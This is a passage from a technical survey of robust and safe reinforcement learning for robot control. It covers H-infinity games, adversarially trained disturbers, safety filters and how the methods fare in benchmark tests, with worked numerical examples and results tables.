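The adversary has a best push only if $\gamma^2>p$. If $\gamma^2<p$, pushing harder always pays. Setting the derivatives with respect to $u$ and $d$ to zero gives the Riccati equation for this system:

$$p=1+\frac{p}{1+p(1-1/\gamma^2)}\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac12\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4}{1-1/\gamma^2}}\right)$$

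The best control is $u=-(p-1)x$. The table shows how the feedback gain $p-1$ changes with the penalty on disturbance energy. The last two columns give the total cost $\sum(x^2+u^2)$ from $x=1$ without disturbances, and the largest cost that one unit of disturbance energy can cause from $x=0$.

| Price $\gamma^2$ | Feedback gain | Cost in calm conditions | Highest cost per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
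| no adversary | 0.62 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| 2.5 | 0.88 | 1.81 | 2.28 |
| just above 2 | nearly 1 | nearly 2 | just above 2 |

At $\gamma^2=4$, the controller performs 3% worse in calm conditions but reduces the worst effect of a disturbance by about a quarter. At $\gamma^2=2$, the equation gives $p=2$, so the condition $\gamma^2>p$ fails. No solution exists for $\gamma^2\le 2$, and for $\gamma^2<2$ the adversary can make the payoff arbitrarily low against any controller.

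The guarantee holds for every sequence of disturbances:

$$\sum_t(x_t^2+u_t^2)\ \le\ p\,x_0^2+\gamma^2\sum_t d_t^2$$

The energy bound limits accumulated cost in proportion to disturbance energy, but it sets no hard limit on the state. Suppose the system fails when $|x|>2$. A single push of 10 from $x=0$ takes the state to 10, so the system fails, even though the total cost with a controller gain of 0.76 is about 167, well within the guaranteed 400. The bound is also uninformative about small pushes that never stop. If $|d|\le0.5$, this controller keeps $|x|$ below 0.66 forever, but after 100 pushes of size 0.5 the energy bound alone would allow $|x|$ to reach 10.

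### From model errors to a learned disturber

A higher gain also protects against some model errors. Suppose the real system is $x'=1.7x+u$ instead of $x'=x+u$. With a gain of 0.62 the state grows by 8% per step, but with a gain of 0.76 it shrinks by 6%. The error acts as a disturbance of $0.7x$, and H-infinity theory guarantees stability if the disturbance depends weakly enough on the state.

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought this idea into reinforcement learning in 2000, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which shares its title with the 2022 review. They added a term such as $\gamma^2d^2$ to the ordinary reward, as a bonus for withstanding a disturbance $d$. Their method trains an actor that chooses the control, a "disturber" that chooses $d$, and a critic that estimates the value. The actor and disturber both try small random changes. When a change does better than the critic predicted,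 the actor shifts towards it and the disturber shifts away from it.

Morimoto and Doya ran one test on a pendulum near its upright position, where the equations are almost linear, starting from a controller that already kept it stable. The learned value function converged to the Riccati solution, and the two policies came close to converging to it. In a harder task, the controller had to swing up a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When they raised these to 3 kg and 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded, but the standard one failed. The standard controller needed fewer swings under the original conditions.

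Researchers still use this formulation. In *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, Lee and Lee (2025) use deep reinforcement learning to apply it to a quadrotor.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to larger neural networks and simulated walking robots. Its method, RARL, replaces the energy penalty with a limit on the adversary's force. In each round, RARL trains the controller for several iterations against a fixed adversary, then fixes the controller and trains the adversary on the negative of the same reward.

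The designer chooses where the adversary can push, and Pinto and colleagues chose weak points, such as a robot's feet. A force at the foot can also mimic the effect of errors in the simulated friction. The table shows the forces in each task and the return of the best policy in tests without disturbances. The baseline is the same learning algorithm, TRPO, without an adversary.

| Task | Adversary pushes on | Baseline | RARL |
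|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2D | both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The best RARL policy was clearly better on two tasks and slightly worse on two others. RARL had the higher average reward over 50 training runs on all four tasks other than the pendulum, so the adversary also made training more reliable. RARL policies performed better when mass and friction changed, and when a new adversary was trained against the finished policy. These results made the method influential, but they cover reward in simulation, not how often a robot fell.

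The force limit determines how cautious the controller becomes. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can prevent the controller from ever doing the task.

### Changing what the adversary controls

Later methods kept the two-player game but changed how the adversary acts on the system. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the adversary interfere with the controller's actions. In one version, the adversary's action $d$ replaces the controller's action $u$ with probability $\alpha$. In the other, the system receives the mixture $(1-\alpha)u+\alpha d$. If a motor can push with up to 12 newtons in either direction, mixing with $\alpha=0.1$ lets the adversary reduce a full push to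 $0.9\times12-0.1\times12=9.6$ newtons.

The designer then only has to choose $\alpha$ rather than a full uncertainty set. But the adversary can act only through the motors, so if a robot has no motor that moves it sideways, the adversary cannot represent a sideways shove. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor acknowledge that their approach does not cover every kind of worst-case disturbance.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky et al., 2020) introduces RAP, which replaces RARL's single adversary with a population of adversaries, for the same reason that ISAACS keeps a leaderboard.

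Other adversaries falsify the controller's observations instead of disturbing the system itself. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains such an adversary together with the controller. Robustness to pushes does not imply robustness to these attacks. In the scalar example, if the sensor error alternates between $+1$ and $-1$, the state swings between about $\pm 0.45$ with a gain of 0.62 and about $\pm 0.61$ with a gain of 0.76. The higher gain resists pushes better, but it is more sensitive to this kind of noise because the controller reacts more strongly to each false reading.

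### Why alternating training can diverge

Two networks that train against each other can cycle, as the earlier section on safety values explained. In H-infinity problems they can also make the system itself unstable. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this with

$$x'=2.7x-0.45u-0.15d$$

and a payoff of $-x^2-u^2+2.07d^2$ per step. At equilibrium the controller uses $u=5.50x$. They assumed that both players know their exact gradients, so random error in the data cannot explain the failures.

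In the first test, training started from $u=4.6x$. Without a disturbance, this controller shrinks the state to 63% of its size at every step. But one unit of disturbance energy can cause about 3.6 units of cost, while the adversary's penalty for using it is only 2.07. The adversary can therefore always gain by making the disturbance larger, so it has no best response. As it trains, it raises its own gain until the state grows without limit.

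The second test started from $u=6.6x$, for which a unit of disturbance energy can cause at most 1.9 units of cost. This time the adversary had a best response, $d=2.56x$, and training found it. The controller then trained against this fixed rule. The adversary's energy penalty subtracts $2.07\times(2.56x)^2$, or about $13.6x^2$, from the controller's cost at each step, while the state adds only $x^2$ plus the cost of control effort. The controller can therefore reduce its training cost by letting the state grow, although real wind would give it no such reduction. Even with minute learning steps, it lowers its gain towards 2.9, where the system becomes unstable.

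Zhang and colleagues propose two changes that prevent both failures:

- Start from a controller against which the adversary cannot profit without limit. If the initial controller does not meet this condition, the program first adjusts it to lower its worst response to disturbances.
- After every small step by the controller, train the adversary until it reaches its best response. The controller then never trains for long against an outdated opponent.

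For linear systems with quadratic costs, this procedure provably keeps the system stable throughout training and converges to the equilibrium. The starting point seems to matter most. After the start at $u=4.6x$ was corrected, even simultaneous updates with equal step sizes converged. In other cases, some schedules that trained the adversary for a few steps at a time failed even from a good starting point.

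RARL limits the adversary's force instead of penalising it, so the controller cannot gain reward from disturbances. The two failures therefore do not carry over exactly, but a related problem does. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. The robot then keeps falling before the controller has learned anything useful. Their remedy uses a dissipation inequality, which limits how much a disturbance can add to a stored quantity. In the scalar example, this quantity is $px^2$, and it may rise in one step by at most $\gamma^2d^2-x^2-u^2$.

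Other remedies change the order of training or the adversary's objective. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) also solves for the worst case in an inner loop before each controller update, because interleaved updates are faster but tend to oscillate. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game*, make the controller the leader and the adversary the follower. Their adversary optimises a mixture of two extreme scenarios for the controller, to keep training difficult but possible. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) rewards both players for acting randomly, which makes the equilibrium easier to find.

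### Disturbances that change gradually

Most of these adversaries can push fully left at one step and fully right at the next, although wind rarely does so. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a limit on the change per step:

$$\|d_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|d_{t+1}-d_t\|\le\bar\epsilon$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$, so a complete reversal takes ten steps. If $\bar\epsilon$ is at least $2\epsilon$, the second limit has no effect.

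Gradual disturbances can be harmful. In the scalar example with a gain of 0.62, the controller's loss per step is five times as large under a steady push as under a push of the same size that alternates between left and right. An adversary without the second limit could also choose the steady push, so the limit cannot make the true worst case worse. But it can help a learning algorithm find a damaging attack, because it leaves fewer sequences to search.

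Liang and colleagues observed this when they attacked a controller trained with an earlier robust method, WocaR-PPO. As they relaxed the limit on change, the attacks became less effective. A perfect attacker would do at least as well under a looser limit, so the attackers with looser limits must have missed stronger attacks. A controller may therefore score well against an unrestricted learned adversary because the adversary searched poorly.

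The GRAD method keeps a set of controllers and a set of adversaries and plays every controller against every adversary. It uses the resulting payoffs to compute an equilibrium mixture for each side. It then trains a new controller against the adversaries' mixture and a new adversary against the controllers' mixture, and adds both to the sets. If the existing strategies form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, the new controller trains against all three adversaries equally often, so it gains little by beating only the latest one.

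Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on five simulated robots, training a new adversary against each finished controller. Under gradual attacks on the observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than that of the strongest alternative. When the adversary altered the actions of a simulated humanoid, GRAD's advantage was 40% under gradual attacks and 17% under unrestricted ones. The method needs several rounds of training, which take a lot of computation. Its convergence proof covers finite episodes with a fixed number of discrete actions, but these robots have continuous actions.

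### Limiting cost under gradual attacks

*TCRL* combines gradual attacks on observations with a limit on cost. Its attacker may change its perturbation by at most $\bar\epsilon_t$ at step $t$, and this limit grows with the size of the previous perturbation:

$$\bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|d_{t-1}\|$$

The restriction can therefore disappear quickly. For example, suppose perturbations can reach 0.05 in either direction, the initial limit on change is 0.01 and $\alpha=0.1$. If the perturbation stays at its maximum, the limit rises by 0.005 per step. After 18 steps it is 0.1, which allows the perturbation to switch from 0.05 to -0.05 in one step.

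TCRL trains without an adversary network. For each state, it computes a set of actions that the controller might take if an attacker falsified the observation, and a critic learns the future cost under the worst of these actions. (The formula for the critic's training target takes a minimum over these actions where the definition requires a maximum, presumably because of a misprint.) The method also limits how strongly rewards at different times correlate and how fast the spread of rewards changes. These limits are meant to prevent an attacker from learning the reward pattern, but the attacker in the tests used trained critics rather than past rewards.

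In the tests, a simulated ball or car followed a circle or ran between boundaries. The table gives the average safety cost for TCRL and for a controller trained against an attacker that maximises cost without a limit on change.

| Task | Gradual attack: TCRL | Gradual attack: alternative | Maximum-cost attack: TCRL | Maximum-cost attack: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 3.84 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 8.58 |
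| Ball, run | 1.56 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 4.58 |
| Car, circle | 2.38 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 2.74 |
| Car, run | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Each method did best against the kind of attack it was designed for. TCRL had the lowest cost under the gradual attack, by a wide margin for the ball and a small one for the car, while the alternative did better on every task under the maximum-cost attack.

The gradual attack was also far from the worst case for TCRL. It was meant to lower reward and raise cost, but TCRL earned more reward under attack than without one on all four tasks. In the car's run task, reward rose from 760 to 900 while cost rose only from 0 to 0.18, so leaving the observations unchanged would have met the attack's objective better.

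In a further test, removing the worst-case cost critic from TCRL raised the cost on every task, for example from 1.56 to 27.60 in the ball's run task. Removing the two limits on rewards lowered the reward TCRL earned, but its cost fell to zero on two tasks. The critic therefore accounts for most of the safety benefit.

### How the methods fare in other people's tests

Designers of a robust method usually choose its tests. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared RARL and RAP with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, on a cart that balances a pole. The tests applied random noise, sudden or sustained pushes, and periodic disturbances to the pole, the motor commands or the sensor readings. PPO, which trains without an adversary, was the most robust overall. RARL did best with random noise on the motor commands, and RAP was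 often less stable than RARL or SAC. Training with random noise generally did not help either.

The comparison is evidence that training with an adversary does not guarantee robustness, but it covers only one simple system and one starting state. Glossop also noted that a controller that failed quickly could score better than one that performed poorly for longer. None of the disturbances adapted to the controller, so the tests did not measure worst-case performance, which RARL and RAP aim to improve.

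Adaptive disturbances can be far more damaging than random ones. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested a walking controller for the four-legged ANYmal robot in simulation, with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. Four standard push tests, including full-strength pushes in random directions, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same force limit made the robot fall every time.

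That adversary did not simply minimise the controller's reward. When Shi and colleagues trained one that did, it failed to make the robot fall. A fall gave a reward of zero, while poor walking brought penalties. If a robot loses 0.1 per step by stumbling, 1,000 steps give a return of −100, so stumbling serves the adversary's objective better than a fall. They obtained falls by penalising the adversary for every step on which the robot stayed up and adding rewards for tilting and shaking it. A controller can therefore stay upright under the attack that most reduces its reward and still be easy to knock over with a different attack.

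Resisting one adversary is also weak evidence that a controller will resist the next. In another test, Shi and colleagues first let the adversary push sideways in only one direction, and retrained the controller until it could resist those attacks. They then trained a new adversary that could push either way, and it made the robot fall again, mostly with pushes from the side that the first adversary could not use. Even with the same permitted forces, a new training run may find an attack that the previous one missed.

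Repeating the cycle can still improve a controller. Shi and colleagues attacked a more robust ANYmal controller, which a team had used in an underground robotics competition, by falsifying its orientation readings and speed commands. The real robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, but not with errors of up to 2 degrees. They then retrained the controller, using learned attacks in 5% of the simulated runs. New adversaries failed to make either the simulated or the real robot fall, even with errors of up to 5 degrees, and the controller's accuracy in following commands hardly changed.

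This result covers only the inputs that the adversaries controlled. The original version of the same controller withstood attacks within the permitted ranges on the orientation readings alone, the speed commands alone or the feet alone, but attacks on any two of these together made the robot fall. Testing each input separately would have missed these failures.

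## One policy for both safety and reward

As the ANYmal tests showed, the attack that most reduces a robot's reward may not be the one that makes it fall. Maximizing safety alone is not enough either, because the safest policy may do no useful work. Suppose the state moves by $x'=x+u+d$, with $|u|\le1$ and $|d|\le0.5$, the system fails when $|x|>2$, and the reward at each step is $x$. The disturbance that lowers the reward most is $d=-0.5$ at every step. A controller trained only against that disturbance learns to aim for $x+u=2.5$, because the disturbance then brings the state back to 2. If the disturbance stops, the state reaches 2.5 and the system fails. The safest policy aims for $x+u=0$ and keeps the state at least 1.5 from the failure boundary, but it earns nothing when $d=0$ and loses 0.5 per step when $d=-0.5$.

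The best safe policy aims for 1.5. A push to the right takes the state to 2, which is still safe, and a push to the left takes it to 1, so the controller receives a reward of at least 1 per step. To find this policy, a program has to use the rightward push to determine which actions are safe and the leftward push to calculate their value.

### Maximising reward within the safe set

The policy iteration of Li and colleagues finds the maximal robust safe set, but the policy it produces is the safest one. In the same paper, *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, they note that a controller can take any action whose safety value stays nonnegative. Their algorithm SAC-RIS builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and trains a separate task policy to maximise reward subject to

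$$Q_h(x,u,\mu(x))\ \ge\ 0$$

where $Q_h$ is the safety critic and $\mu$ is the trained adversary. The program trains the critic, the adversary, a fallback policy and the task policy together. It enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, so the task policy maximises the expected return plus $\lambda Q_h$.

Two simplifications weaken the constraint. First, all states share one multiplier, $\lambda$, which rises only when the average of $Q_h$ over the sampled states is negative. If nine states have a value of 0.3 and one has −1, the average is 0.17 and $\lambda$ falls, although one action in ten is unsafe. Second, the adversary learned to attack the fallback policy, and it chooses its push from the state alone. In the example above, the fallback at $x=1$ aims for 0, where pushes to either side do equal harm, so the adversary may settle on pushing left. A task action that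 aims for 2 then seems safe because the leftward push takes the state to 1.5, but a rightward push would take it to 2.5.

Li and colleagues tested SAC-RIS on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to reach a target quickly while keeping a pole within 0.2 radians of upright. In the other, a quadrotor had to follow a circle while staying between heights of 0.5 and 1.5. The disturbances were up to half as strong as the controls. They compared SAC-RIS with SAC-Lagrangian, which limits expected cost, and RAC, which learns a safety value without disturbances. Under attack from the SAC-RIS adversary, both of these methods violated the limits substantially, while the trained SAC-RIS policy had no violations and a high return. Without disturbances, SAC-RIS again had no violations, and its return was about the same as the others'.

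The results show that a safety value learned without disturbances does not protect against them. They are weaker evidence that SAC-RIS withstands the worst case, because it was tested against the same adversary it had trained against. Training also produced considerable safety violations, so Li and colleagues advise training only in a simulator.

### A second adversary for performance

SAC-RIS also uses its safety adversary to estimate rewards, which can lead to poor choices. Suppose a drone can take two routes, both safe, and side winds are the greatest danger. The exposed route earns 10 in a side wind but only 2 in a headwind, while the sheltered route earns 6 in either. A program that estimates rewards under side winds chooses the exposed route, although the sheltered route has the higher worst-case reward.

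In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, Li and colleagues present DRAC (dually robust actor-critic), which adds an adversary that tries to lower the reward. When the state is inside the maximal robust safe set, the controller maximises its worst-case return using only safe actions. Outside the set, it maximises only the safety value.

The exact version of the method, dual policy iteration, repeats four steps:

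1. Evaluate the safety policy against its worst disturbances and improve it, once or several times. This gives a current safe set and the actions that keep the system inside it.
2. Compute the worst-case return of the task policy.
3. In every state of the current safe set, choose the action probabilities with the highest worst-case return, using only the safe actions.
4. In all other states, copy the safety policy.

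The safety policy can always be deterministic, but the task policy may need to randomise, because the adversary that tries to reduce reward does not know which action the controller has drawn.

Copying the safety policy outside the safe set is useful because the worst disturbance may never occur. For example, the earlier cart at $x=1$ with a speed of 1.2 is outside the set, but full braking still keeps it on the track when there is no wind.

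Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to optimal ones when the dynamics are deterministic and there are finitely many states, actions and disturbances. As in policy iteration for safety alone, the safety discount factor must be close enough to 1, and the safe set never shrinks, so the task policy never loses options.

The neural version replaces the single multiplier with a network $\lambda(x)$ that gives each state its own weight, so a large margin in one state no longer offsets a violation in another. Outside the estimated safe set, training pushes the weight towards a fixed maximum, so safety dominates the objective. At each simulated step, the disturbance comes from one of the two adversaries, chosen at random.

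Li and colleagues compared six methods on a cart with a pole, a racing car with seven state variables and a two-legged walker with 17. The table shows whether the trained policies kept within the safety limits.

| Method | Adversary in training | No attack | Attack on safety | Attack on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a bonus for safety | none | no | no | no |
| RARL with a bonus for safety | reward | no | no | no |
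| SAC-Lagrangian | none | yes | no | no |
| RAC | none | yes | no | no |
| SAC-RIS | safety | yes | yes | yes |
| DRAC | safety and reward | yes | yes | yes |

SAC-RIS stayed safe under attacks on reward even though it had not been trained against them, as the theory predicts. The second adversary therefore mattered for performance, and DRAC earned considerably more reward than SAC-RIS. DRAC also earned more than SAC-Lagrangian and RAC when there was no attack. However, both attackers came from DRAC's training, so the tests favoured DRAC in the same way that the earlier tests favoured SAC-RIS.

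### Capping the reward by the safety value

Rao and colleagues put both aims into a single value function. Their joint Bellman equation is

$$Q(x,u,d)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,\,g(x)\}+\gamma\min\Big\{r+\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{u'}\min_{d'}Q(x',u',d')\big],\ Q_h^{\pi}(x,u,d)\Big\}$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step, between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and $Q_h^\pi$ is the discounted safety value of the policy $\pi$ that picks the best action according to $Q$. When the margin and the safety value are high, the two minimums have no effect, and the right-hand side is the usual reward plus the discounted future value. When the safety value is low, it caps the value of the action, however much reward the action would bring. If it is negative enough, the joint value is negative too, and the controller prefers any safe action. A single adversary minimises $Q$, so it attacks safety where the cap applies and reward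 elsewhere.

The cap compares a total reward with a safety margin, which usually have different units. Suppose a robot's safety value is 0.5 metres and it can earn up to 1 per step, so with $\gamma=0.95$ its return can reach 20. The cap then keeps the joint value at about 0.5 whether the robot earns 1 per step or 0.1, which leaves almost no incentive to earn more. If the designer measures the margin in centimetres, the cap is 50 and has no effect.

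Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by a factor $K$, which leaves the sign of the safety value unchanged. Their main theorem requires

$$K\ \ge\ \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the lowest unscaled safety value that any safe policy has anywhere in the safe set. For the robot above, $K$ must be at least 42 if $\delta$ is 0.5 metres and 2,100 if it is 1 centimetre. With $\gamma=0.99$ these figures are almost five times as high.

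If $\delta$ is zero, no finite $K$ is enough. This happens with the earlier robot that moves on the integers from −3 to 3, because its margin $2-|x|$ is 0 in the outermost safe states. Redefining the margin as $2.5-|x|$ leaves the same states safe and raises $\delta$ to 0.5. This change does not work for a typical continuous system, where the safety value falls to zero at the edge of the safe set.

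Another theorem applies when $K$ is too small for the first. With $K=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the robot loses no more return than it would by always keeping its safety value at or above 2.1 centimetres. But the theorem assumes that some policy can keep the value that high starting from every state in the safe set, which is impossible from an edge where the best achievable value is zero. Designers tune $K$ by hand, and Rao and colleagues warn that high values of $K$ can make training numerically unstable.

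The safety critic learns faster than the joint critic so that it can keep up with the changing policy, and the ratio of their learning speeds grows without limit during training. Rao and colleagues prove that learning converges to the highest worst-case return among safe policies when the sets of states, actions and disturbances are finite. The proof assumes that learning ends up close to value functions that already give nonnegative values to safe actions and clearly negative values to certain combinations of unsafe action and disturbance.

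The theorem also assumes that the safety critic gives a negative value to every action that could take the system out of the safe set under some disturbance. This may fail when transitions are random, because the critic averages over next states. If the next state has a safety value of 1 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%, the average is 0.8, and the action looks safe. The theorem does not cover safety during training.

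The neural version, JointSAC, trains its adversary much as ISAACS does, with unequal learning rates for the two players. Rao and colleagues tested it on 11 simulated tasks with adversarial disturbances, running 1,500 episodes per task. For four tasks, the table compares JointSAC with a least-restrictive safety filter and with PPO-Lagrangian, which limits expected cost.

| Task | JointSAC: reward | JointSAC: cost | Filter: reward | Filter: cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: cost |
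|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 | 0.03 | 1,170 | 0.00 | 1,074 | 0.97 |
| Walker2d | 2,870 | 0.00 | 973 | 0.00 | 3,963 | 0.25 |
| Ant, speed limit | 941 | 0.00 | 674 | 0.05 | 113 | 0.89 |
| Walker2d, speed limit | 1,842 | 0.01 | 547 | 0.35 | 1,583 | 1.56 |

JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 on every task, and it earned more reward than the filter on all but one. Each method's average cost rounded to zero on seven of the 11 tasks, but the filter's highest was 0.35. A fall in the Hopper task apparently costs 1, so JointSAC still fell in about 3% of episodes. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximation breaks the strict safety guarantee.

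### Learning inside a fixed filter

A designer can also build a safety filter first, then use an ordinary learning algorithm to train a policy for reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment. The task policy proposes an action $u$, the filter turns it into $\phi(x,u)$, and the policy receives the resulting reward and next state. The learning algorithm needs no information about the filter.

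Their theorem applies to a perfect filter, one that is least-restrictive and makes no errors. If training starts inside the maximal safe set, the system stays safe throughout. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment. The best policy in that environment, run through the same filter, gets as much reward as the best safe policy.

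The best return in the filtered environment equals that of the best safe policy. It is at least as high because the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, and it cannot be higher because every filtered policy is itself safe.

In the opening example, a perfect filter allows any action with $|x+u|\le1.5$. Suppose it replaces any other action with the fallback, which aims for 0, and suppose no disturbance actually occurs. A policy trained without the filter always pushes right, so under the filter it chatters between 0 and 1, as described earlier, and earns 0.5 per step on average. A policy trained with the filter can learn to aim for 1.5 and stay there, which earns three times as much. If the filter were too cautious and allowed only $|x+u|\le1$, no policy could earn more than 1 per step.

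In this approach, the filter can guard against the worst disturbance while the task policy maximises its expected reward under the disturbances that occur in training. The reward therefore has no worst-case guarantee, unlike in DRAC. Rao and colleagues mention another drawback, action aliasing. If the filter replaces different proposed actions with the same action, their outcomes are identical, so the learning algorithm gets no information about which proposal was closer to a good one.

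Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, which had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive fast around a circle inside a square wall in the other. One filter used a learned safety value, while the other simulated the fallback at every step to check that the car could stop safely. The simulation filter had no violations during training in any of five runs per task. The learned-value filter had some, but fewer than CPO or SAC without a filter. The filtered policies' final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered policies, and the simulation filter also made learning much faster on the circle task.

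These figures count only violations that occurred while the task policy was training. The fallback needed its own training first, in a simulator where failures do no damage. The car is an easy case because it is safe once it has stopped, whereas a walking robot cannot safely stop mid-step.

### Competing robots

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the idea to games between robots. Its method, S2C, first uses MAGICS to train a safety filter against an opponent that tries only to make the robot fail. It then keeps the filter fixed and trains the task policy against opponents that try to win. The paper proves that, if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies. No opponent committed to safe play can then exploit either player, but the theorem doesn't cover opponents willing to take risks.

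In the main experiment, two simulated quadrupeds raced to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. S2C won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90.0%. The best unfiltered competitor, whose training episodes ended at the first violation, won 56.0% and avoided violations in 84.2%. *Turning Safety into Competence* also measured how far the strongest opponent in the pool could exploit each method, as the opponent's share of wins minus its share of losses. The difference was 0.11 for S2C and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the other methods, even though some of the opponents played recklessly.

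The same paper tested adding the filter only after training. The table gives the results for a second game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

| Training method | Wins without filter | Safe games without filter | Wins with filter added | Safe games with filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at first violation | 68.1% | 69.7% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 51.4% | 68.9% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
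| CPO | 22.3% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63.0% | 67.6% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

S2C, which trained inside the filter, won 77.5% of these games and was safe in 87.9%. Adding the filter after training made three of the four other methods safer but reduced the win rates of three of the four. Their policies had not learned to work with the filter and kept choosing actions that it had to override. This is strong evidence that the task policy should train with the filter it will use.

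Li and colleagues noted that DRAC could in principle compute the whole safe set before training the task policy. They expected this to work poorly with neural networks, because the safety critic would have trained on different states from those the task policy visits. S2C trains in that order and still beat the competing methods. The mismatch in states may explain some of its violations, since a perfect filter would have prevented every violation in runs that started from a safe state.

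In hardware trials against a human, the S2C robot reached the target line in seven of ten attacks and held the human off in seven of ten defences. It avoided safety violations in eight attacks and nine defences, compared with six attacks and eight defences for the strongest competitor. With ten trials per role, this difference in safety could easily be chance. The robot trained with CPO had no violations in defence, but only because it wandered across the field, and it never stopped the human from scoring.

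### Robustness without a trained adversary

Soft actor-critic, on which SAC-RIS, DRAC and JointSAC all build, rewards a policy for keeping its actions random. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, argue that this bonus can itself make a policy more robust, provided that failures carry a large enough penalty. Their objective is

$$\text{expected return}+\alpha\cdot\text{entropy}-p\cdot\text{risk}$$

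The entropy and the risk are both discounted sums over time. The entropy sums a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and the risk sums a signal that marks failures. The designer sets the temperature $\alpha$ and the penalty $p$.

In a state with $n$ safe actions, a safe policy can have an entropy of at most $\ln n$. In a grid world with four directions, this limit is 1.39 in open ground and 1.10 next to a cliff, where one direction is fatal. With $\alpha=1$, the maximum entropy bonus is therefore 0.29 lower for each step beside the cliff. This also lowers the value of states that lead to the cliff, so the policy is more likely to take routes with more safe actions.

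The penalty cannot make the random policy perfectly safe, because the entropy bonus leaves every action with some probability. Suppose a safe and an unsafe action are equally rewarding, except that the unsafe one incurs an immediate penalty $p$. The policy then chooses the unsafe action with probability $1/(1+e^{p/\alpha})$. For $p=5$, this probability is 0.7% when $\alpha=1$ and 27% when $\alpha=5$. Reducing it to 0.7% when $\alpha=5$ takes a penalty of 25.

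Massiani and colleagues prove, for finite deterministic systems, that a high enough penalty makes every unsafe action as unlikely as desired and brings the policy as close as desired to the best policy under a strict safety constraint. A deterministic policy that always takes the most likely action is then completely safe. These proofs cover safety without disturbances, and experiments show that the policy also withstands disturbances.

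In one experiment, a pendulum earned reward for leaning towards 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold, and it failed if it leaned beyond 90 degrees. At higher temperatures it settled closer to upright and withstood stronger random noise on its motor commands, although it had trained without noise. A simulated hopping robot also became more robust as the temperature rose, but it hopped more slowly, and in some cases it learned to stand still.

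The method is attractive because it needs only a standard algorithm and a penalty. But the tests used only random noise, not a learned attack. The number of safe actions is also an imperfect guide to robustness. A drone one metre from a wall may have as many safe actions as one ten metres away. The entropy bonus then treats the two positions alike, even if a strong gust could drive only the nearer drone into the wall.

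## Checking a learned certificate and choosing the disturbance set

Most of the guarantees so far assume an exact safety value and a disturbance set $D$ that contains every disturbance the robot will meet. A deployed robot may have neither, because its network only approximates the value and the designer may have chosen the wrong $D$, an error that checking the network more carefully does not correct.

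### What a run of successful trials proves

The simplest check is to run the robot many times and count the failures. If each independent run fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that $N$ runs all succeed is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $N=50$, this chance is 5% when $\varepsilon$ is about 5.8%, so 50 runs without a failure, like those of the simulated quadruped in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, rule out only failure rates above about 5.8% at 95% confidence. Lowering this bound to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. A single failure in 50 runs raises the bound to 9.1%.

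The calculation covers only the starting states and the adversary used in the trials. If the trained adversary has missed an attack that always makes the robot fall, a million successful runs against that adversary would still lower the bound on the failure rate to 0.0003%, even though the failure rate under the worst disturbance is 100%.

### Correcting a learned safe set with rollouts

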